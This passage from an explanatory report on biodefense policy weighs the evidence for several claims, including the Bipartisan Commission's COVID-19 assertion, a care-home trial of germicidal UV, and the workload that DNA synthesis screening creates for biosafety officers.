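Other claims have less evidence to support them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) asserts that COVID-19 would have been less deadly in the United States if the government had promptly carried out the commission's 33 earlier recommendations. That may be true, but it can't be tested, and the commission was judging its own advice. The Belfer Center's summary of *Deterrence by Resilience* acknowledges that regulation often brings compliance costs and argues that safety also benefits industry, but it doesn't quantify either.

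The results for indoor air are modest so far. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, tested ultraviolet air treatment in Australian care homes. They found no significant reduction in infections on their main measure and a fall of about 12% on a secondary one. Cleaner air might bring other everyday benefits. One prototype detector in the American programme can already identify a dust mite allergen that triggers asthma attacks, but a prototype is little evidence of what a building-wide system would save.

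Natural disease can't justify screening and data controls, so their supporters have to keep the burden low. This is easier for screening, since most customers are buying harmless DNA and need only show who they are. Even so, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the new American policy, expects it to create a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers.
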